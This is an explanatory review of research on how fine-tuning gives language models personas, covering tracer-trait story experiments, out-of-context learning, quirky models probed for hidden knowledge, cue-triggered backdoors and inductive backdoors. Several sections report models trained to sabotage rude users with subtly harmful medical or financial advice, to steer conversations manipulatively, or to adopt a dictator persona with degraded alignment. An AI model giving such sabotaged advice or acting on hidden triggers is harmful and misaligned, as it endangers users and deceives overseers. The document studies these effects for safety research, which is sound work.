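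In 1928, the psychologist J. A. Glaze measured how much meaning nonsense syllables already had for people. He asked students whether each syllable meant anything to them, and the share who said yes was its association value. Later researchers counted how many words people could write down in response to a syllable in one minute. People consistently learn material with a high association value faster. Researchers can measure this value before an experiment and choose syllables with matching values.

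Frederic Bartlett, whose *Remembering* (1995) first appeared in 1932, also began with nonsense material, and recalled that the result was "disappointment and a growing dissatisfaction". According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett argued that nobody can fully remove meaning from material that calls for a human response, and that trying to do so creates artificial conditions, so researchers can learn little about everyday life from the results. Bartlett also disliked that the method required "a perfectly automatic attitude of repetition" from the learner. Kihlstrom, in *Memory Research*, quotes this phrase but grants that Ebbinghaus succeeded to some extent in showing that scientists could study the mind with their usual tools.

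Bartlett was right that no material is meaningless, but Glaze's work shows that experimenters can still use nonsense syllables if they measure how much meaning remains. The complaint about artificial conditions is harder to answer. Ebbinghaus anticipated it and replied that physicists also study frictionless machines and freely falling bodies, which rarely occur in nature. The comparison is fair if associations disturb learning as friction disturbs a machine. But if people remember things largely through associations, excluding them removes much of the process being studied. Ebbinghaus's syllables still produced regular results, such as the finding that forgetting is fastest in the first twenty minutes after learning.

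Ebbinghaus was his own subject, and he also feared that he might try harder when the results went against his expectations. This worry applies to models too. His remedy was to have a second person serve as the subject without asking about the purpose of the tests. In the sabotage experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the researchers likewise did not tell the model that played the user which behaviour they were looking for.

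### Measuring associations before training

The web text used to train a model covers bees, crows and almost anything else an experimenter might think of. In English writing, bees often stand for diligence and crows for bad omens, so bees may suit a helpful character better than a dismissive one. Swapping the animals between the characters reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If bees were 20 points easier to attach to helpful characters, and no other pairing had such an advantage, 10 of those points would remain in the average over both versions and look like an effect of helpfulness. Repeating the experiment with unrelated traits helps, and *Story Imprinting* did so with characters who talk like pirates or in Shakespearean English.

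Labels have associations even when they seem incidental. In the university experiment with otters and octopuses, the university's name played no part in the stories, but the assistant adopted the elite characters' habit 49.6% of the time and the others' habit 21.7% of the time. Made-up names don't completely solve this problem. Young children tend to match round-sounding words such as "bouba" to rounded shapes, and a language model splits an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces that have their own associations.

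A trait can have a low base rate and still carry many associations. Malice does, though chat models almost never show it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the steering effect of a trait's vector did not closely follow how often the model managed to express the trait when prompted. Experimenters who only count spontaneous mentions of a trait may therefore miss what the model already represents.

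A better way to test a label is to have the untrained model continue many sentences of the form "Pangolin is an assistant that", count how often each planned trait appears, and drop any pairing that is already common. To test a trait, the experimenter can extract its persona vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted such vectors from base models, which are not trained to obey system prompts, by describing a character called Alex and asking what he would do in various situations. A vector for talking about bees would probably exist, because a model can act out almost any short description, so the experimenter would need to check whether it points in a similar direction to the vectors for malice, humour or other loaded traits.

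The Bayesian form of the persona selection model suggests a more direct measurement. If a trait is arbitrary with respect to malice, the ratio

r = P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, careful)

should be close to 1 for the training responses y. An experimenter can estimate r by prompting the model to play each character and comparing the probabilities it gives to the same response. The ratio has to be very close to 1, because small differences multiply over a dataset. If r were 1.01 for every example and the malicious character started with 1% of the weight, it would have half the weight after about 460 examples. Real training need not follow the formula so strictly, and thousands of examples written from one template are hardly independent pieces of evidence. Still, the calculation is a good reason to score the trained model and its control for malice, humour and other traits that nobody meant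 to train.

A trait's strangeness may itself be evidence about the character. Someone who is told not to edit a draft and replies with facts about bees is probably joking, or is a character in a comic story. Talking about bees may therefore be unrelated to malice but still suggest humour, and training on it could make the assistant more whimsical in general. A model might also treat such an example as a sign that it is being tested. Wagoner describes a similar problem in Bartlett's laboratory, where people tended to adopt an "analytic" attitude and worry more about details and accuracy than in ordinary life.

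Swapping bees and crows cannot reveal this problem, because the two are equally silly, as are otters, octopuses and pirates. Some evidence suggests that the models in *Story Imprinting* had not simply begun to play a comic part. They mostly continued the conversation sensibly and kept identifying as AI, though some seemed slightly more human after the trigger. A dull trait would make a stronger test, and the researchers used one in a further experiment, where the characters' body language implies that they like or dislike working on spreadsheets. The assistant picked up these preferences too.

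Dull traits take more responses to study because models often show them already. Kimi-K2.6 preferred spreadsheet tasks to emotional support 36% of the time before training and 43% after training on neutral stories. If each choice were scored as yes or no, detecting a five-point rise from 43% would take about 1,550 responses per group, ten times as many as detecting the same rise from 0.1%.

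## What have invented traits and labels shown about how fine-tuning instils a persona?

*Story Imprinting* used nonsense traits to find out which characters in a training text influence the assistant. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on thousands of short stories about people, then held ordinary conversations with the models to see whose habits had carried over. They chose nonsense habits, which they call tracers, partly because models almost never show them without such training, and partly because any character can be given one. If one character mentioned bees and another mentioned crows, whichever one the assistant brought up would show which character it had taken after.

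### Friendly helpers and their rivals

A language model wrote each story by first writing a dialogue between a helper and a help-seeker, then adding third-person narration around it. In half the stories, the help-seeker firmly rules something out partway through, such as a particular ingredient or piece of software, and from the next line on the helper works a fact about bees into every reply. In the other half, nobody forbids anything and no animal appears, so the model trained on the stories could not simply learn that every story contains an animal. Each dataset had 8,000 stories, divided evenly between two kinds of character, with the same split within each kind.

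One kind of character was a friendly, competent helper, much like a chatbot. The other was a rival, and the researchers used five different rivals that varied in how much they resembled the assistant.

| Rival | How it differs from the friendly helper |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic helper | Gives correct advice, but mocks the help-seeker |
| Dismissive helper | Wants the conversation to end and never answers the question |
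| Saboteur | Sounds like an expert, but gives advice that makes things worse |
| Peer | Works on the problem as an equal and asks questions too |
| Help-seeker | Asks for advice instead of giving it |

The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on each dataset. A second model then chatted with it about everyday matters, such as a barbecue or a new puppy, and after two exchanges told it not to do something. The assistant adopted the friendly helper's animal more often than the rival's in every pairing. The gap was widest with the dismissive rival, whose animal appeared in about 10% of conversations, while the helper's appeared in about 50%. It was narrowest with the help-seeker, whose animal appeared in about 20%, while the helper's appeared in about 30%. These figures average over both ways of assigning the animals. GPT-4.1, tested with three of the rivals, picked up the habits less often but showed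 the same pattern.

The researchers call this the affinity effect: the assistant takes on traits more readily from characters who resemble it.

### Does the habit belong to a character?

Both animals follow a prohibition equally often in the stories, so a simple word pattern in which "don't" leads to an animal can't favour one of them. A more plausible alternative is that the model may have learned a compound trigger, in which helpful talk followed by a prohibition leads to bees, while curt talk followed by a prohibition leads to crows. The assistant's replies are full of helpful talk, so it would end up mentioning bees even if the model had learned nothing about characters.

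To test this, the researchers put the prohibition in the user's first message, before the assistant had written anything. The friendly helper's animal was still the more common, although both were rarer. The saboteur sounds just like the friendly helper and can be told apart only by the consequences of his advice. The assistant still adopted the friendly helper's animal more often than the saboteur's, so the model had apparently learned from what the advice would do as well as from its tone. However, the two sets of stories may also differ in plot, since the saboteur's victims sometimes object or watch things go wrong.

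System prompts gave stronger evidence. A model trained with the dismissive rival switched to the dismissive character's animal when its system prompt told it to be dismissive. It had therefore learned both habits, and the persona it was playing determined which one appeared. The dismissive prompt also brought out the sarcastic character's animal in models whose training stories contained no dismissive character, which would not happen if the trigger needed an exact match. The prompts for the saboteur and the peer had weaker effects, mostly suppressing the friendly helper's animal.

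The researchers then varied how closely the assistant resembled an invented helper who is sarcastic, uses numbered lists and ends every reply with a sentence in French. As system prompts gave the assistant more of these features, in two different orders, it mentioned the ordinary helper's animal less and this character's animal more. Two features were enough for his animal to dominate. This shows that similarity matters, but not that it has to be similarity of character, since lists and French are matters of style.

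The chat format might also have explained the result. In training, the assistant wrote the stories at a user's request, so it might have absorbed the habits simply because they appeared in its own replies. To test this, the researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories alone, then used sample dialogues to make it play either a helpful AI or a bored, sarcastic man called Fred. The AI more often adopted the friendly helper's animal. Fred more often adopted the animals of the sarcastic and dismissive characters, but he still adopted the friendly helper's animal rather than the peer's or the help-seeker's. Neither the AI nor Fred appeared in the stories, so the model must have linked each habit to a type of speaker rather than to one individual. The effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

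They explain all this without assuming that the model contains characters. Let L(story) be the model's internal state just after the prohibition in a story, and B the talk about bees. Training teaches the model that

L(story) → B

and the habit carries over to a conversation to the extent that L(chat) is similar to L(story). The earlier conduct of whoever is speaking affects this similarity a great deal. Whether the speaker is human seems to matter little, because in preliminary tests stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better.

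This account fits the results but is too vague to predict them. The researchers do not say how to compute the similarity, and they did not examine the models' activations. The explanations "the assistant resembles this character" and "this conversation resembles that story" will be hard to tell apart until someone measures L in advance and predicts which animal will appear.

The university experiment came closest to separating the two, because only the university's name distinguished the elite helpers, whose animal the assistant favoured, from the others. Deference to prestigious sources is a poor explanation, since talking about otters is not a claim that a prestigious degree could make more believable. However, this best-controlled version of the affinity effect was also the most fragile. In stories with rich narration, the gap was 28 points for otters and octopuses but only 3 for dolphins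 and elephants. With sparser narration, the gaps were 22 and 25 points respectively. When the researchers repeated the otter experiment on Kimi-K2.6 at the higher learning rate they had used for bees and crows, the gap was only about 3 points (26.5% against 23.3%).

### The same method with traits that matter

*Story Imprinting* also tests harmful advice, preferences and moral beliefs. In the advice experiment, a helper gives good advice until the help-seeker insults him, and then gives subtly bad advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained this sabotage. The stories were about low-stakes everyday problems, while the test conversations included insulin doses, mortgages and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. After training with 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice to 16% of rude users and no polite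 ones, compared with 0.9% of rude users after training with none. Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to 18.6% of rude users after 100 sabotage stories and to 59.9% after 2,000.

Some of this could be appeasement rather than sabotage, so a second test used fixed messages. In one scenario, the user mentions a past allergic reaction to naproxen, later insults the assistant's writing style, and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, a drug related to naproxen. In this test, 100 sabotage stories had almost no effect on GPT-4.1, while 2,000 led it to recommend the unsafe option in 8.4% to 64.4% of replies, depending on the scenario. After 100 stories, Kimi-K2.6 recommended the unsafe option in 3.2% to 21.5% of replies, but in the ibuprofen scenario even the control model did so in 12.6%. The evidence that stories can instil sabotage is therefore good, but the evidence that 100 are enough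 is weaker than the first test suggests.

The preference experiment used the spreadsheet stories, in which only body language shows how the helper feels about the work. Two language models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either model found an explicit preference. The moral belief experiment used the stories that link views about future generations to universities. In the table, "towards" means stories in which the helper likes spreadsheets or the elite speakers favour future generations, and "away" means the reverse.

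| Measure | Model | Before training | Control | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Kimi-K2.6 | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Chooses logic puzzles over comforting media | Kimi-K2.6 | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |
| Gives future-focused answers to moral questions | GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 21.1% |
| Gives future-focused answers to moral questions | Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3% | 61.3% | 84.2% | 61.8% |

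No story mentioned logic puzzles or comforting media, so the assistant had acquired a taste for analytical work in general, not just for spreadsheets. The preference result also held for Latin and botany. The moral results were lopsided, because giving the present-focused view to elite speakers left Kimi-K2.6 with the same views as random assignment did. Most of the shift in its views came from reading moral arguments at all, whoever made them.

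These experiments show that meaningful traits, like nonsense ones, can spread from a human character to the assistant. They do not show that the affinity effect applies to harmful traits, because the researchers never gave sabotage to one kind of character and a competing reaction to another. The bee and crow experiments remain the main evidence on which characters the assistant picks up traits from.

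### Chatbots known only from descriptions

In *Story Imprinting*, the training data includes examples of the habit. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether a description alone is enough. It trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 base models on statements about Pangolin and the six other fictitious chatbots, with no examples of their responses, and then prompted the models to respond as each one.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot. It did the right task at most 6% of the time, which they attributed to noise in the scoring. When they instead used 300 ChatGPT paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots doing other tasks did not help without the paraphrases. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but acting on that knowledge was harder, and larger models were better at it.

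Since the name Pangolin gives no hint of German and the training text contained no German replies, a model that answers in German must have turned a statement into behaviour. It may have only linked two words, so that "Pangolin" in the prompt makes German more likely, without forming any idea of a chatbot called Pangolin. A harder test left out the name and mentioned only the company that makes the chatbot, which the model had learned about from separate documents. The best model scored 9%, although with one prompt GPT-3 answered as Pangolin in German most of the time. A chain of two associations, from the company to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German, would still explain that. Each chatbot also had only one task, which GPT-3 already knew how to do, so the experiment shows a model using a familiar skill under a new name.

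The same paper includes an experiment in which a description changed what a model learned later. The researchers took LLaMA-7B models trained on the descriptions and gave them reinforcement learning on film reviews, with the reward

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and is_german is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt named Pangolin but was in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, models that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Control models had the same training without Pangolin's descriptions. They never discovered German and earned about 0.95. This is a well-matched control, so the descriptions clearly caused the difference. After the reinforcement learning, however, the German-speaking models tended to use German even when the prompt named another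 chatbot. The name had helped them find the behaviour, but the behaviour was no longer specific to the name.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* later tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to persona. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots. They then showed it sample replies as though it had written them, and asked for its name and behaviour. After German replies, it often said it was Pangolin. It did not reliably recognise Albatross, which in this paper gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and after replies full of words beginning with vowels it was *less* likely to name Axolotl than before. GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

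The researchers also found that GPT-4o learned Axolotl's habit more readily from examples if it had first been fine-tuned on the descriptions. The control was GPT-4o with no earlier fine-tuning, so the benefit might come from training on text about vowels, or from any earlier fine-tuning, rather than from what the model learned about Axolotl. Training a control on the same descriptions with the names shuffled would show whether the information about Axolotl matters.

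The 2023 finding that descriptions can affect behaviour has held up in a much stronger model. The more ambitious idea, that the model stores a persona it can recognise from the persona's behaviour, has clear support for only one of the three chatbots. That chatbot answers in German, which is an unusually conspicuous trait.

### Bob's mistakes

A label can also separate what a model knows from what it expresses. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. They trained eight models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. When the prompt names Bob, for example, the model accepts the answer to an addition problem if its first digit is one too high, and calls a review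 positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model playing Bob still represents the right answer. They trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read the model's activations, to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts without further training. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so that 0.5 is guessing. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

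(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

where A is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe only on easy questions and tested it on difficult ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the way up. Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer instead.

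This result depended on the invented rules. When a model makes mistakes of its own, an experimenter can't be sure whether it could have answered correctly. Here the same model answers the same question correctly for Alice, and the experimenter knows exactly which mistake to expect from Bob. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can give a model a second way of answering without removing its ability to answer correctly. However, the models barely learned Bob's rule for capital cities, which was to answer yes if the city is the largest in its region, perhaps because that answer is so often right.

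Calling Bob a persona is more doubtful, because he has no manner or values and his name may switch the model between two answering rules. Several datasets also ask questions of the form "Does Bob think that…?". A model that answers these with Bob's mistake is reporting his opinion accurately, so it would be unsurprising if it also represented the truth. Mallen and colleagues also never swapped the names, so Alice was always right, although this probably matters less.

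Later work showed that the name had affected some of the results. The 2023 study included an anomaly detector, which learns what activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flags any that look different. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) pointed out that a detector could do this just by detecting that the name was not Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 for which the model behaves like Alice and 16 for which it behaves like Bob, trained the detector on four of the Alice-like names, and tested it on other names of both kinds. Detection improved on only one dataset, and in many cases it became much worse.

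Another of their results suggests that the detectors were not responding to mistakes as such. On Llama 3.1 8B, one detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on questions where the two kinds of name lead to the same answer and 0.77 on questions where the answers differ. The detector may have picked up which group a name belonged to, or the model may use Bob's rule even when it gives the right answer. A set of 16 names that share one rule is a little more like a type of speaker, but the names have nothing else in common, so the model still has to memorise which ones follow the rule. The probe results do not depend on the detector, and Johnston and colleagues did not overturn them.

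### Telling "you" from Quanta-Lingua

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn one goal for itself and another for a named character, and then say which is whose. They used a game called Make Me Say, in which a manipulator tries to get the other player to say a secret codeword that the manipulator must not say first. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on games that the manipulator had won, cutting each one off before the codeword appeared. For five models, half the data had no system prompt and used the codeword "bark". The other half had a system prompt telling the model to simulate "Quanta-Lingua", a made-up name, and used the codeword "ring". For another five models, the codewords were swapped.

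The researchers then asked each question twice, once about "you" and once about Quanta-Lingua. On most questions, the models beat the baseline for both and did about as well on one as on the other. When asked which of the two was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given codeword, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.82. Because the researchers swapped the codewords, the models can't have relied on a prior link between Quanta-Lingua and rings.

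A model could still answer this question correctly if it had learned only one of the two goals, by ruling out the other option. To test this, the researchers replaced "you" with a decoy that sounded like the obvious answer, such as "RingBot". The fine-tuned models gave Quanta-Lingua a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.01 for GPT-4o without the training. When the decoy replaced Quanta-Lingua instead, "you" received only 0.18, again compared with 0.01. The models had evidently learned something about both, but more about Quanta-Lingua. Betley and colleagues suggest this is because a model already has ideas about itself and none about Quanta-Lingua. If so, experiments with invented names may exaggerate how easily fine-tuning can change the assistant persona.

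Another experiment in the paper began without a second character for contrast. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 choices in which it always took the riskier option. The training text avoided words such as "risk", yet when they asked the model for one word about its attitude to risk, it answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" in 97% of cases. It also tended to describe other people as risk-seeking, including a user's friend Lucy, about whom it knew nothing. The researchers then added questions about six other people, answered as the original model would answer them. This nearly eliminated the spillover, even for people who were not among the six, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. Fine-tuning on one character's behaviour therefore does not by itself teach the model whose behaviour it is. *Story Imprinting* had such contrasts built in, because every rival reacted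 differently to the same prohibition.

The same study gives the strongest reason to doubt that the models had learned about characters. Betley and colleagues replaced Quanta-Lingua with a meaningless number. If a user's "SEP region code" began with 392, the codeword was "bark", and if it began with 718, it was "ring". With the code in the prompt, the models answered questions about their goal roughly as well as models trained on a single codeword. They also gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the user's message, although models trained on the same data with the codes shuffled gave it 0.75. The models could not work backwards from a codeword to its name or code in either version. A number has no personality, so a model can pass most of these tests by learning which goal goes with which cue.

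Fine-tuning may change the model in an even simpler way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined several cases in which fine-tuned models act on facts that their training data only implies. In many of them, LoRA fine-tuning had in effect added one constant steering vector, which pushed the model towards a general concept whatever the prompt. Training such a vector directly could produce the same generalisation. That would explain why a model trained to take risks also calls Lucy a risk-taker. More surprisingly, a constant vector was enough even for a backdoor, where the behaviour is supposed to appear only after a trigger. Later layers can presumably combine the vector with the contents of the prompt, so conditional behaviour does not prove that fine-tuning stored a separate character for each condition.

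It is unclear whether one vector could also produce bees for a friendly persona and crows for a dismissive one, and *Story Imprinting* does not test this. Its results remain the best evidence that a trait can attach to a kind of character, because a trigger such as a region code does not become more effective as a persona grows more sarcastic. But in every experiment here, the new habit or goal is a single item, which a cue can trigger as well as a character can. The difference between a cue and a character should show when a character has several linked traits and the model learns only some of them.

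## Does training one part of an arbitrary persona bring out the rest?

If a model stores a persona as a bundle of traits, training it on some of them should make it show the others too. This is the sharpest prediction of the persona selection model. To test it, researchers need training data that shows only some of a persona's linked traits, and a way to measure whether the model expresses the rest.

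### The prediction in numbers

Suppose a persona has 1% of the model's weight before training, and that persona is four times as likely as any other character to produce each training example. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the persona's odds by four. After four examples, its odds have risen from 1:99 to 256:99, a weight of about 72%.

Suppose also that the persona has a second trait that never appears in the training data. The persona shows this trait in 90% of its responses, while other characters show it in 2%. If p is the persona's weight, the model should show the second trait at a rate of 0.9p + 0.02(1 − p).

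| Training examples | Weight of the persona | Expression rate of the untrained trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 39% | 37% |
| 4 | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 91% | 82% |

Both columns follow an S-shaped curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports such a curve for a model whose prompt was filled with up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a psychopath. Steering shifted the curve as though it had changed the persona's prior weight. However, the evidence added up more slowly than in the made-up example. The log odds grew with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is positive. If α were 0.5, four examples would count as two, and the persona would stand at 14% instead of 72%. Bigelow and colleagues drew their test questions from the same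 set as their examples, so they measured how a model picks up a trait it has been shown and did not test whether other traits follow.

The made-up example leaves out an important competing hypothesis, that the model is the ordinary assistant with one new habit. If this hypothesis also starts at 1% and explains the training data as well as the persona does, each has a probability of 42% after four examples, and the probability of the untrained trait reaches only 39%. More examples of the same kind cannot raise that probability above 46%. More varied examples can, because one persona explains them all, while the ordinary assistant would need a separate new habit for each. Berczi, Kim and colleagues made this argument in 2026, and it implies that a bundle of traits should emerge more readily when the training data covers several of them.

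### Fabien Roger's passwords

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, used a bundle with no prior meaning, a list of random passwords. Developers sometimes train a model against its worst outputs, which may contain a leaked password or a security hole. Roger wanted to know whether a model could later produce text it had only ever been trained to avoid, and was not studying personas.

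Each password has 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26. A model that has memorised nothing can at best give each correct token a probability of 1/26, or about 3.8%. Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters, in three phases.

1. He fine-tuned the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". No password appeared twice, so the model learned the format and guessed at chance.
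2. He drew up a list of 2,560 passwords and used direct preference optimisation to make the model prefer a fresh random password to a listed one after "regular". Each listed password came up 60 times. To give it an especially low probability, the model had to memorise it.
3. He fine-tuned the model to write 95% of the listed passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the earlier training. He held out the other 128, so the model never saw them after "reverse".

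In the second phase he also froze the later half of the network. This forced the model to store the passwords in earlier layers, where it could still use them in another context.

The measure is the average log-probability of the held-out passwords after "reverse", at the point in the third phase where it is highest:

M = max over t of (1/NL) Σₙ Σₗ log P_t(token l of password n | "reverse")

Here N is the number of passwords, L is their length and t is the training step. Any value above log(1/26) means the model is drawing on passwords it has only been trained to avoid.

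Over eight runs, the held-out tokens were on average 13% more likely than chance, at about 4.3% instead of 3.8% (p < 0.0003). Over a 16-token password, that compounds to a factor of about seven, but the probability of the whole password was still only about one in 6 × 10²¹. Picking the best moment in training biases the measure upwards, so Roger also applied it to new random passwords. These came out slightly below chance, which makes the bias an unlikely explanation. The effect was fragile. It appeared only briefly, during the third phase, and only in some Pythia models. It vanished when Roger removed the two prefixes, stopped freezing the later layers, or held out at least 25% of the list.

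### Is a password list a persona?

The Center on Long-Term Risk later included this experiment in a list of cases where personas seem to drive generalisation. In each case, the model acquires a persona, researchers train it on part of what the persona does, and the model then does the rest. In one, researchers used synthetic documents to introduce a persona that is aware of being evaluated. When they fine-tuned the model on some of the persona's traits, such as adding type hints to Python code, it also began to use emojis and mention evaluation in its reasoning. On this reading, Roger's second phase introduced a "persona" that writes certain passwords, and his third phase brought it out.

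The comparison makes some sense under the centre's loose definition of a persona as a collection of correlated propensities. The password experiment also has an advantage over the others, because no text given to Pythia linked the passwords, and they had nothing in common except that Roger had trained the model to avoid them. Synthetic documents can state outright which traits belong together, as the descriptions of Pangolin did with German.

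A simpler explanation, which involves nothing resembling a speaker, is shared memorisation. The model may store one list, and the prefix may determine whether listed passwords become more or less likely. Roger himself sketches a circuit like this. Training the model to reverse the effect for 2,432 passwords would then also reverse it for the other 128, because they all depend on the same mechanism.

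The conditions the effect needed also fit a switch better than a character. If the model suppressed each password separately in its last layers, it would have no common list to switch on, which would explain why Roger had to freeze those layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found something similar for unsafe advice. It spread less from medical questions to other topics when they fine-tuned only the last three layers than when they fine-tuned only the first three, but sycophancy spread about equally in both cases. The limit on held-out passwords is also hard to explain under the persona reading. Someone who has typed 1,900 passwords from a list of 2,560 very probably has the whole list, so by Bayes' rule the remaining quarter should have become much more likely.

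A second list would help decide between the two explanations. Experimenters could randomly assign half the passwords to Alice and half to Bob, make the model memorise both lists under those names, and train it to write some of Alice's under a new prefix. If only the rest of Alice's passwords became more likely, the model would be grouping them by writer. If Bob's became more likely by the same amount, the training would have released suppressed text in general. Roger's comparison passwords were new to the model, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

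### Two characters made to order

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave two writers, Alice and Bob, different habits. They put the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the opposite. Each begins by giving a name, as in "I am Alice". The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on 1,500 of these responses. The model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

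They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about what the original model had scored, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero because it refused every B question. Training on B instead led the model to answer as Bob. The reward did not depend on names or refusals, so the model picked up both as a side effect of being trained to answer correctly.

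The researchers describe the fine-tuned model as a weighted mixture of policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

where πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that character i gives response y to prompt x, and wᵢ is the character's weight. In a simplified version, where the characters cannot change and training can only adjust the weights, they prove that those with less than the highest reward on the training questions lose all their weight. What the winners do on other questions makes no difference. This is the persona selection model with reward in place of likelihood.

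Another version has twenty characters and six labels. Each character answers under three labels and refuses under the other three. After training on A, D and F, the model almost always chose the one character that answers under all three. The model scored about 60% on those labels and zero on B, C and E.

This effect is far larger than Roger's, and the experimenters had made the links themselves. But the design lets the model rely on the character's name. Each response in the fine-tuning data concerns one question under one label, so Alice's correct answers and her refusals never occur together. Only her name connects them, and the model writes it before answering. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model only to start with "I am Alice", with her other habits following from those words. In the twenty-character version, the name even states the behaviour: the character who answers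 under A, D and F is called ADF. The researchers tried replacing the names with the language of the character's reasoning, English or Chinese, but that also identifies the character in the response. An experiment without any such identifying mark would be a harder test.

Fine-tuning had also shown the model all of these habits shortly beforehand, so the reinforcement learning selected between two existing sets of habits. The experiment does not show how the model would fill in a trait it had never seen the character display.

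### Old birds and a dictator's biography

Pretraining text contains much richer bundles of traits. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow, harmless data and found that the models' behavior changed on topics the data didn't cover. For example, after training on archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. *The persona selection model* explains this by treating the training data as evidence about a character. Someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century and so has nineteenth-century beliefs about other things.

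The result is good evidence that a model can infer a whole setting from one small part of it. It is weaker evidence that a model can infer a character this way, because the model may have shifted towards text of that period in general, which need not express any particular personality.

Another of their datasets contains 90 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked. The answers are all harmless and identify him only in combination. A model fine-tuned on them takes on his identity and also answers unrelated questions differently, some of them harmfully. The effect resembles emergent misalignment, although the training data contains no bad behaviour.

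Berczi and colleagues tested whether the same facts work without fine-tuning. They put zero to 32 of the facts into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, then asked it one question. Five of the questions were about its identity, such as its name and its mother's name, and five were unrelated, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

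The share of answers that identified the model as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, reaching half at about six facts and nearly 100% by 15. Alignment scores on the unrelated questions fell over the same range, from about 92 to about 53 out of 100, as expected if the model's identity and views belong to one bundle. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74, because the persona has little effect on the answers to many of them. GPT-4.1 changed less. It identified as Hitler in at most about 90% of answers, and its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

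The midpoint alone does not reveal how unlikely the persona was to begin with. If the evidence adds up simply, the midpoint falls at

k = log((1 − p) / p) / log r

where p is the persona's prior weight and r is how many times likelier each fact is under that persona. A prior of 1% with facts that are 2.15 times as likely gives a midpoint of six. So does a prior of one in a million with facts that are ten times as likely. The steepness of the curve separates the two cases, since after three facts the persona would stand at 9% in the first and 0.1% in the second.

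Berczi and colleagues think that fine-tuning and prompting add to the same log odds, and they tried to use prompts to counteract fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then gave it prompts full of ordinary assistant answers, for instance that it has no physical form and so does not wear glasses. After two passes through the training data, these prompts recovered 68% of the lost alignment, but after five passes they recovered only 14%.

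Other results fit this pattern less well. The bird names and lists of German cities and Israeli dishes had almost no effect in a prompt, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that a prompt can only bring out a persona that is common and coherent in the pretraining text. They may be right, but the bird names do work in fine-tuning, so the model must contain something for fine-tuning to select. Perhaps the model can treat the names in a prompt as a format to copy.

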